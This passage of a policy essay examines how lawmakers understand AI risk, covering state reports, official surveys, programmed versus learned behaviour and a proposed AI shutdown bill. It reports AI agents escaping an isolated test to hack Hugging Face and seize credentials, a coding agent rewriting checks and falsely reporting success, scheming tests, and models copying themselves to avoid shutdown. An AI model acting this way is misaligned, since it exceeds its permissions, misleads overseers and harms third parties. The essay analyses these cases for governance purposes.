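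Critics such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, were not reassured. He objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously promised its institute would deal with a wider range of harms. He and Kyle may both be right, since an institute that does little work on bias can still lose the authority to do more. But the new name did not exclude the researchers' concern about control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to addressing these risks.

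The American announcement had a sharper political tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But CAISI kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, and the trade publication FedScoop judged its main role more or less unchanged. The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate that a present model helps with a cyberattack, but not yet what a more capable successor would do, which is what many safety researchers worry about most.

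By November 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to include "Super Intelligence". ABC News reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's. The British institute had also dropped the word "safety" from its name, so that change does not explain the American centre's troubles.

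### What state committees wrote

The reports of American state committees on AI are better evidence of which risks lawmakers have in mind than names and slogans are. Migineishvili and colleagues searched for such committees in all 50 states and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025.

The team first compared how much attention the reports gave to benefits and to risks in nine areas, such as health and education. A report scored 0 for a benefit it left out, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion, and the team scored risks the same way. With 18 reports, the highest possible total for an area was 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. In agriculture the reports discussed benefits but no risks. Fifteen of the 18 reports gave responsible governance as one of their purposes,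 so these scores don't show that the committees were complacent. But the committees tended to describe benefits area by area and risks in general terms.

For the second comparison, the team used the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. One researcher matched each risk in the state reports to the catalogue's 24 categories and consulted the others when necessary. The team then compared the share of reports that mentioned each risk with the share of catalogue documents that did.

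| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Fraud and scams | 44% | 40% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

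The paper's text gives the 13% figure, but the paper also gives 16%. The 16% is more likely to be right because it corresponds to three of the 18 reports, while no whole number of reports corresponds to 13%. The gap is very large with either figure.

The committees thought of safety mainly as protection from particular harms, and on those harms they largely matched the researchers. They hardly mentioned national security or catastrophe. They also paid little attention to whether AI systems are reliable, although this is an ordinary product safety concern that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

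The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The catalogue consists of documents written to classify risks, so they naturally list more of them than a five-page state report does. Migineishvili and colleagues treat the catalogue as representing human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and related fields such as AI ethics. It is not a sample of alignment research, and a comparison with alignment papers would probably show an even wider gap on AI pursuing its own goals, and perhaps a narrower one on discrimination.

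The division of responsibilities between state and federal government may also explain part of the gap. A state runs schools, courts and benefit offices, so it is directly responsible for bias in their software. Defence against foreign cyberattacks and weapons is largely a federal matter, so a state committee could leave these threats out and still consider them serious. This explanation works less well for AI pursuing its own goals, which no level of government had clearly taken responsibility for when the committees were writing.

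Transparency may mean something different in the reports than it does to interpretability researchers. Many reports presented it as a way to reduce bias, which suggests that companies have the relevant information and should disclose it. Interpretability researchers are concerned that companies don't fully understand their own models. The catalogue puts both concerns in one category, so readers can't tell from its numbers how often each came up.

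### What officials answer in surveys

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The two samples contained different people, but both were random, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

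Most of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) in the years up to 2050, and more than half expected it to make war between great powers more likely. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be bad rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% a year later, while the share who expected it to be good fell from 37% to 22%.

Across both years, 72% of the officials asked supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". This is probably the closest measure of officials' support for AI safety, but it combines three aims, so officials who care only about bias could agree, as could those who care only about dangerous malfunctions. Each official also saw only five of the fifteen policy proposals, so the figure is based on about a third of the sample. Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about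 AI, and most did not expect to have to make any within the next few years.

Surveys of national legislators are scarce. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which the polling company YouGov conducted among British members of parliament, found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. More recent evidence is weaker and comes from a conference on AI in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, attended by about 200 legislators, parliamentary staff and experts. *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025), from the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, reports that the members were deeply concerned about missing safeguards. The Welsh Parliament's account of the same meeting, the Senedd's *Report into the Role of Parliament*, mentions members who don't yet understand AI well enough to legislate on it. Legislators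 who attend such a conference are hardly typical of their parliaments, though one would expect them to know more about AI than their colleagues.

### A test case: a chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a depressed man talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for a month. It first suggests that he find help, later begins to agree with his despair, and finally encourages him to hurt himself. Nearly everyone would call this chatbot unsafe, but several official meanings of "safety" do not cover this case.

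| Sense of "safety" | Does it cover the case? |
|---|---|
| Protection from listed harms | Only if the list includes it; 27% of the state reports mentioned toxic content, and 27% overreliance and unsafe use |
| Product safety | Yes, because the product harms a customer in ordinary use |
| National security | No, unless, for example, a hostile government built the behaviour in |
| Prevention of catastrophe | No, because bills such as SB 1047 concern mass casualties or enormous damage |
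| Research, broad sense | Yes, as a harm from an AI system |
| Research, catastrophic sense | Not directly, though the same flaw in training might matter in a more powerful system |

The British institute's announced priorities include fraud and child sexual abuse but not self-harm, so another part of government would have to handle this case.

If the man had deliberately tricked the chatbot into dropping its safeguards, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would suggest a security problem, because it connects safety with unintended harm where nobody is attacking the system. *The Conscience Fallacy*, however, counts foreseeable misuse as part of safety, and it is easy to foresee a desperate user looking for a way round the safeguards.

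Now suppose he used no tricks, and the company had a working filter for such conversations but switched it off because it annoyed customers. Preventing that requires no research, and ordinary product law would be a sensible remedy. Suppose instead that the company trained the model to refuse and found nothing wrong in thousands of short test conversations, but the behaviour appeared after weeks of talk, perhaps because training had rewarded agreeable answers. The company could still withdraw the product or limit the length of conversations, and a regulator could order it to, but the regulator could not order a reliable repair if nobody knows how to make one.

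## Whether AI behaviour is programmed or learned

The behaviour of modern language models comes largely from training, and even the people who trained them understand it only in part. Most software, by contrast, does what its programmers wrote. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, someone typed in the wrong rule, and a programmer can find the line and correct it. It is natural, but mostly wrong, to think of a language model in the same way and assume that if a chatbot lies, an engineer must have written something that makes it lie.

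### How a model acquires behaviour that nobody wrote

Suppose a company trains a model to write computer code by setting it thousands of tasks and scoring each answer with an automatic check. Some answers pass the check without doing the job. They score the same as answers that work, so training makes both kinds more likely, and the finished model may report that a job is done when it isn't. No engineer wrote an instruction to deceive anyone, so searching the company's code for one would find nothing.

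Engineers can build language software that explicitly defines how words are related. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes a system like this, where anyone can look up why two words count as similar. Language models instead learn statistical associations from trillions of words. ARI says a model with only explicit relationships would be far less capable, because language models get their power from these looser associations. So a company that can't explain one of its model's answers isn't necessarily hiding something.

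Nobody can yet read a model's parameters and predict everything the model will do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessing in a podcast that developers might understand 3% of how AI systems work. That figure was offhand, and interpretability research has advanced since.

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and tells lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built". The slogan usefully corrects the idea that developers program all of an AI's behaviour, but it can mislead people into thinking they program none of it. Mitchell (2024), an AI researcher, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that the ability to speak human languages "does not magically emerge", and that machine learning is not just like human learning.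 Besides choosing the training data and how the model is scored, developers write ordinary code around the model, such as filters, and usually give it written instructions before each conversation. A chatbot's behaviour is therefore partly written and partly learned, and it can be hard to tell from outside which part caused a particular answer.

### What the difference changes in a law

If engineers programmed a faulty behaviour, the fault can be traced to them and fixed. A law can describe the fault, order the company to remove it and fine the company if it refuses. If the model learned the behaviour, the company can retrain it to make the behaviour rarer and test the result, but may be unable to guarantee that the behaviour will never return. Retraining can also change other behaviour unintentionally.

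A law that forbids a model from ever showing a certain behaviour may in effect ban the model, because no company can honestly promise to comply. A legislature might want that if the behaviour is dangerous enough. It becomes a problem when legislators expect companies to fix the behaviour and are surprised when they withdraw the product or break the law instead.

The fact that an AI system learned its behaviour doesn't excuse the company that developed it. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay if the dog bites someone, even though the owner didn't design its behaviour. A legislature can likewise make developers pay for harm whether or not they could have prevented it. But it would be a mistake to make liability depend on finding the engineer who wrote the harmful behaviour, since there may be no such person.

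Transparency rules depend on the same distinction. During Idaho's 2019 debate on software for pretrial decisions, the bill's sponsor complained that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". A supporter from the American Bail Coalition said that with an open-source system "you'll get the information you want". As Jacobson and colleagues report, the final law opened all documents about such tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. This resolves the sponsor's complaint for a tool that adds up points for age and past convictions, because anyone can read the weights. It would do much less for a language model, which has billions of parameters, none of which is simply the weight it gives to a defendant's age.

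Official guidance can contain a similar mistake. The IPU advised parliaments in 2024 to "clearly communicate when AI outputs are probabilistic rather than factual". *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) calls this requirement meaningless for language models, because all their output is probabilistic. A model produces a correct date and an invented one by the same process, so a parliament would have to label every output. The advice makes more sense for software that copies votes from a database, which the IPU may have had in mind.

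### A refusal with four possible causes

At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system could stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), a news report on Min's website, describes his concern. If a model did decline to help an officer plan a strike, the remedy would depend on what caused the refusal.

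| Source of the refusal | What would change it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate filter blocks such requests | Switching off the filter | Requests that the filter was rightly blocking also get through |
| The company's written instructions tell the model to refuse | Rewriting the instructions | The model may not follow the new ones every time |
| The company trained the model to refuse violent requests | Further training | The model may become more willing to help criminals too |
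| Nobody intended it, and it arose from training for another purpose | Finding out what triggers it, then further training | It may return in a situation that nobody tested |

In the first three cases, somebody at the company made a decision, and the government can bargain over it or overrule it. In the fourth, the company may be as surprised as the officer. A contract requiring obedience would give the government someone to sue, but it wouldn't make the model reliable. It is unclear which of these cases McGuire feared, because he could have made the same remark whether he thought engineers write a model's morals or thought a model might develop them in training.

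### What advocates learned from briefing lawmakers

The longest record of lawmakers encountering these ideas is ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in which García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and the other 14 were for staff only. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, the House of Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Parliamentarians were "very surprised to learn" that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do so. García Martínez mentions this surprise when discussing the start of the campaign, so it may describe 2024 better than 2026.

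The earlier account, from May 2025, covers about the first 70 parliamentarians. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and that the recipes were bad.

Some people at these briefings assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. This belief is related to the idea that AI behaviour is programmed. If engineers write all of a machine's behaviour, a machine that does something they didn't write seems to need a mind of its own. Training can also explain such behaviour. In the coding example, the scoring rewarded false reports of success, and consciousness played no part.

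Another parliamentarian trusted a company's board to stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by an advocate, describes a similar unspoken belief in policy discussions, that "surely the people building it know how to make it safe". This belief is more reasonable when developers wrote every line of a program than when they have to run experiments to find out what their product does.

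The American records give a somewhat different impression. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue by Akash and hath (a pseudonym), describes about 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Staff asked what a large language model is, how it differs from other AI, and how many companies build frontier models. Most had no strong prior views about AI risk, though some were already worried about machines like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The dialogue doesn't mention anyone who thought engineers had programmed a model's behaviour. People who ask what a language model is may have no mental model of it yet, which is probably easier to fix than a wrong one.

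García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who met a member of the House of Representatives in February 2025. The member didn't know that people can't easily interpret how language models work. Two months later, the director of a congressional district office asked the same advocate for material to help explain what a data centre is.

### How much weight these records can bear

The observers in all these records wanted something from the people they observed. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction risk, and García Martínez uses their surprise to argue for more briefings. Wasil was developing a proposal for licensing frontier AI. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* interviews staff of the Center for AI Policy, who met more than 50 congressional staff members while drafting a model bill. Advocates will tend to remember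 the meetings where an explanation seemed badly needed, though their motives don't make the accounts false.

The lawmakers also chose to attend. ControlAI wrote to as many parliamentarians as possible and met those who accepted. Its supporters later introduced their colleagues to the group. Wasil emailed staff who already handled technology policy. These people may have known more about AI than their colleagues, or they may have accepted because they knew they understood too little.

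No one tested what the lawmakers believed before a briefing or what they remembered afterwards, and García Martínez doesn't say how many were surprised. Both Wasil and García Martínez warn that people in these offices rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. The same politeness might lead them to exaggerate their surprise.

Even if the lawmakers' surprise was sincere, it is hard to interpret, because they learned at the same time that AI systems sometimes deceive people and resist shutdown, and that nobody programmed them to. Only surprise at the second point suggests they believed AI behaviour is programmed. The first point could surprise an AI researcher too, since most of those in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence, which predicts resistance to shutdown, or had only heard of it.

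Some of the evidence that advocates show lawmakers comes from tests in which people wrote the models' goals. García Martínez recommends a 2024 study in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, examined scheming. Testers gave models a written goal and placed them in situations where deception would help to achieve it, but nobody wrote the deception itself. A lawmaker who hears only that "nobody programmed it" could easily think that the models chose their goals too.

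A mental-models interview would ask a lawmaker why a chatbot might lie before the interviewer explained anything. Controlled research on legislators is possible. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly sent six different emails about AI to about 7,300 American state legislators.

### Evidence from outside the campaigns

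No published academic interviews seem to have asked legislators where a model's behaviour comes from. In July 2026, Migineishvili and colleagues wrote that "little is known about what factors policymakers consider when legislating AI". Surveys measure confidence instead. In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, 30% of local American officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, but nobody checked whether those officials understood AI better than the rest.

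The closest academic evidence comes from the European Parliament, and it partly contradicts the advocates. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed 42 statements by members of a special committee on AI at two hearings in autumn 2021. Several members clearly didn't think engineers write a system's faults into it. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques traced bias to unrepresentative training data and added that racism and sexism can appear even when the data are representative. Pilar del Castillo Vera pointed out that a carefully tested system may still produce biased results in real use. Elena Kountoura said bias is difficult to detect in some systems because they are opaque.

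Other members put too much trust in the technology. Adriana Maldonado López was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases. Kosma Złotowski doubted that a decision based on objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory, and thought overriding such decisions might amount to "manipulating the technology". He too thought the behaviour came from the data, but he trusted the data more than most researchers would.

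Gilles Lebreton asked whether AI could now create "its own selection criteria", so that some bias might be artificial in origin. Chiappetta treats this as a sign that some members considered AI sentient, but Lebreton may simply have meant that AI can derive criteria nobody wrote down. A system trained on past hiring decisions does this without any awareness. If that is what he meant, his view was closer to the researchers' than Chiappetta suggests.

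These members sat on a specialist committee and heard from expert witnesses, so they probably knew more than most of their colleagues. They were also discussing bias, which had been in the news for years, while ControlAI's briefings were about deception and shutdown. A person can know that a hiring tool learns prejudice from old records and still not expect a chatbot to learn to lie. Chiappetta cautions that party politics shaped the questions, so they are an imperfect guide to what members believed.

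In *From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of AI in fact-checking, government respondents in Germany and Ukraine suggested that officials need to learn that AI is several different approaches with different levels of risk. Some systems that meet a legal definition of AI follow rules that people wrote, some learn from data, and many products combine the two, so whether AI behaviour is programmed or learned depends on the system.

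### Legislators with technical training

Some legislators already understand this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes most congressional offices as much less prepared. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". His account broadly agrees with Wasil's. He too has a reason to notice the gap, because his organisation runs courses for such staff, but he isn't campaigning to prohibit superintelligence.

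García Martínez found that the tone of a meeting depended less on a lawmaker's party than on factors such as a background in computer science, but doesn't explain what difference that background made. Such a background may not always help. Someone who wrote conventional software for twenty years has good reason to expect that every fault can be traced to a line of code, and might give up that expectation more slowly than a colleague who has never programmed.

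People who understand how models are trained can still disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor know as well as any safety researcher that models learn their behaviour, but they disagree with many safety researchers about whether people can control AI without first solving alignment.

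## Shutdown powers and the legal meaning of loss of control

Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey did not agree that we can always turn AIs off. In 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress proposed bills that would require a shutdown capability, the technical means to stop a model running or cut off access to it. Politicians call this a "kill switch". How useful a kill switch is depends on whether the model runs on its developer's servers and whether anyone notices a problem.

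### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own and that it had been testing how well they could hack. It had reduced their safeguards because a test can't show how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try.

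OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers without open internet access. The agents got past the isolation and went looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and attacked it to get them. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against the goal of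 finding a solution.

OpenAI could stop its own test, but for weeks the people in charge didn't understand why they should. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed. By 11 July, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

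Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, linked them to the attack a day later, and then deactivated the research model. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on shutdown powers. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies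 that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released this year would fall outside the rule because it earned nothing last year. The rule makes more sense if the phrase means all of a company's systems above the $100 million threshold, but the text is unclear.

A covered company would need to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as having a company slow a system down, disable one capability, or move a service that depends on the model to an earlier version. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions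 for CIOs*, describes the aim as "a graduated response".

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

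None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing". A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and if the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. A federal appeals court could also review the order. Fines would reach $2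 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

Supporters describe this power somewhat differently. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only among the factors for DHS to consider when writing rules. An emergency order requires that an incident has already happened, though it need not have hurt anyone.

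### Unintended goals and lost control

Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario occurs when a covered system, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples, though other cases can count: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (parameters). The definition doesn't require any harm, and it would apply even if an engineer switched the system off a second later.

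Researchers usually mean something much worse by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes a similar risk, that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

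California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but it doesn't define "loss of control."

| Document | What counts | Must someone be hurt? | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No definition | Yes, for a report | It doesn't specify |
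| EU code of practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | No | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Systems operate outside anyone's control | No | Yes |

The bill sets a low threshold for a good reason. An order to shut a system down is useful only while somebody can still carry it out, so a law that applied only after loss of control in the researchers' sense would apply too late. But using "loss of control" for both meanings invites misunderstanding. If companies reported forty loss-of-control scenarios in a year, a legislator might conclude that people had almost lost control of forty machines, while a researcher reading the same files might find forty badly behaved programs that someone had switched off.

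One remedy would be to grade the cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, grades them by severity and duration, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A law could require records of deviations and reports of bounded loss of control, and grant emergency powers for anything that seemed likely to become strict loss of control.

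A definition based on intended goals also includes some things that researchers would call misuse. When a model helps a customer plan a fraud, it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, even though the customer controls it. The developer and the operator may also intend different things. If a military model refuses to help plan a strike because its developer trained it to refuse, it disobeys its operator in a high-stakes setting while doing what its developer intended. The bill doesn't specify whose intention counts.

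The definition leaves out the gradual loss of influence that worried some of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety*. If officials and managers hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take any of them back, each system may still be doing what its operator wanted.

### Four hard cases

**A coding agent that cheats.** A company asks an agent to repair a program. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the automatic checks so that the broken program passes, then reports that the job is done. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and acknowledges that current frontier models still do it. The bill's definition applies if the agent's goal is described as passing the checks, which nobody wanted for its own sake. But one could also describe the goal as finishing the job, which the user did intend, and object only to the method. If the agent hid the change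 from a monitoring tool, the bill's provision on concealment would apply regardless of the agent's goal.

The developer might therefore have to report an everyday nuisance to DHS. The secretary is unlikely to shut down a model over it, and the bill forbids disproportionate orders. The greater danger is that officials would miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

The Hugging Face attack grew out of a structured test, and Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill exempts whatever happens in one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and notes that the bill covers systems offered to others, while OpenAI had not released the model involved. Lieu's office still says the bill addresses the problems caused by the incident.

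A government lawyer could reply that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, because nobody was testing Hugging Face's servers. The bill's wording makes this harder to argue than it should be. It defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place "in a controlled environment", but it makes "other structured testing" a separate category without that condition. A test might therefore keep its exemption after the environment is no longer controlled. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack would answer the objection about unreleased models but not the one about testing.

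The gap may be due to timing, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. Whoever wrote the exemption was probably thinking of ordinary tests, where it makes sense. Testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report a national emergency each time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. A narrower exemption could protect that work by covering only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

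California already has a somewhat narrower rule, which requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts deception during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a similar test might not qualify for the exemption.

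The same question has come up in Europe. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape hardly fits. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption means the Act doesn't cover such testing. By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Reuters, so it apparently doesn't think the exemption rules them out.

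A model's weights are a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model. Suppose a thief or the model itself copies the weights. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute mentions controlled tests in which advanced models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. The bill would probably count a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, so DHS could issue an order. But the developer could switch off only its own servers. Its customers would lose the service, and the copy would keep running.

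A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop the copies people download. The bill directs DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it revises the definition of a covered company. But it doesn't specify whether a company that both publishes a model's weights and sells access to the model would have to be able to stop downloaded copies.

Companies may use models that automate AI research only internally, as many of Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviewees expected. Whether the bill would cover these models again depends on the phrase "such technology". If the phrase refers to one system at a time, the bill would not cover a model that no customer can use. If it refers to everything above the training threshold, a company that sells one large model would need a shutdown capability for all its models above that threshold, including internal ones. The second reading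 would serve the sponsors' purpose better.

This may matter most for internal models, because they work close to their developer's own controls. Axios reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. A system with access like that might be able to interfere with the alarms that would lead someone to shut it down.

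### What a shutdown order can reach

The US government had in effect already shut down two frontier models a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the order to Amazon researchers finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model find security weaknesses and show how to exploit them. Commerce lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models.

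This worked because customers never have a copy of the model. They send requests to servers that the company controls, and the company can stop answering. Anthropic knew which models the government meant and obeyed the order. The models had not escaped or resisted anyone, and the government was worried about what people might do with them.

The June order is therefore little evidence of whether anyone could stop a system working against its developer. It also isn't clear that Lieu's bill would have authorised the order. The bill's list of covered incidents doesn't include bypassed safeguards, unless every misuse counts as a goal the developer didn't intend. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the June order and the Hugging Face attack, but neither event clearly meets the bill's conditions for an emergency order.

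Stopping a system that hides what it is doing is much harder, because somebody has to suspect it first and tests may not give them a reason to. FindLaw, a legal information website, asks how anyone will know if AI systems become very good at hiding their capabilities. The bill treats concealment as an incident, but the duty to report begins only when the company becomes aware of it, so a company would not have to report concealment it never noticed. At OpenAI, people saw some of the signs but didn't connect them for weeks, and those agents left messages that investigators could later read.

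The agents took their first steps against Hugging Face on 10 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement eleven days later. Speed also matters, then, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report, and a company that used them all could report an attack of that length after it was over. DHS might hear of it earlier from the victim, as everyone did in this case.

A proposed British amendment would give the government powers to shut down data centres. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, so even a stolen copy would probably run in a data centre, and the data centre's owner could cut the power without the developer's help. This would address one weakness of a switch that only the developer can use.

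It would also be a cruder measure, because a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and government offices as well as the AI system, and all of them could lose their services. The government would need to know which building to shut, which is difficult if the copy is hidden or spread across several sites. British ministers have no power over data centres abroad. If a model ran in Virginia and served users in Leeds, they could at most try to block access from Britain. The power could still be useful, but ministers would be wrong to expect it to work against every dangerous AI system.

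### Who should hold the switch

The sponsors' first argument is that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, according to Lieu's office. Lieu, who studied computer science, argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. A person who could ignore a bad answer may not have time to stop a transfer of money. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares the bill to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. He expects companies that can shut their agents down to win customers for riskier work.

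These arguments are strong for hosted services. A requirement to keep a working switch, and to know what else would fail when someone uses it, doesn't depend on solving alignment. Even someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could support this requirement, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes. Lieu's office goes further when it says 86% of voters support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The bill can require a company to maintain the capability, but it can't guarantee it will work on a system that has evaded its developer.

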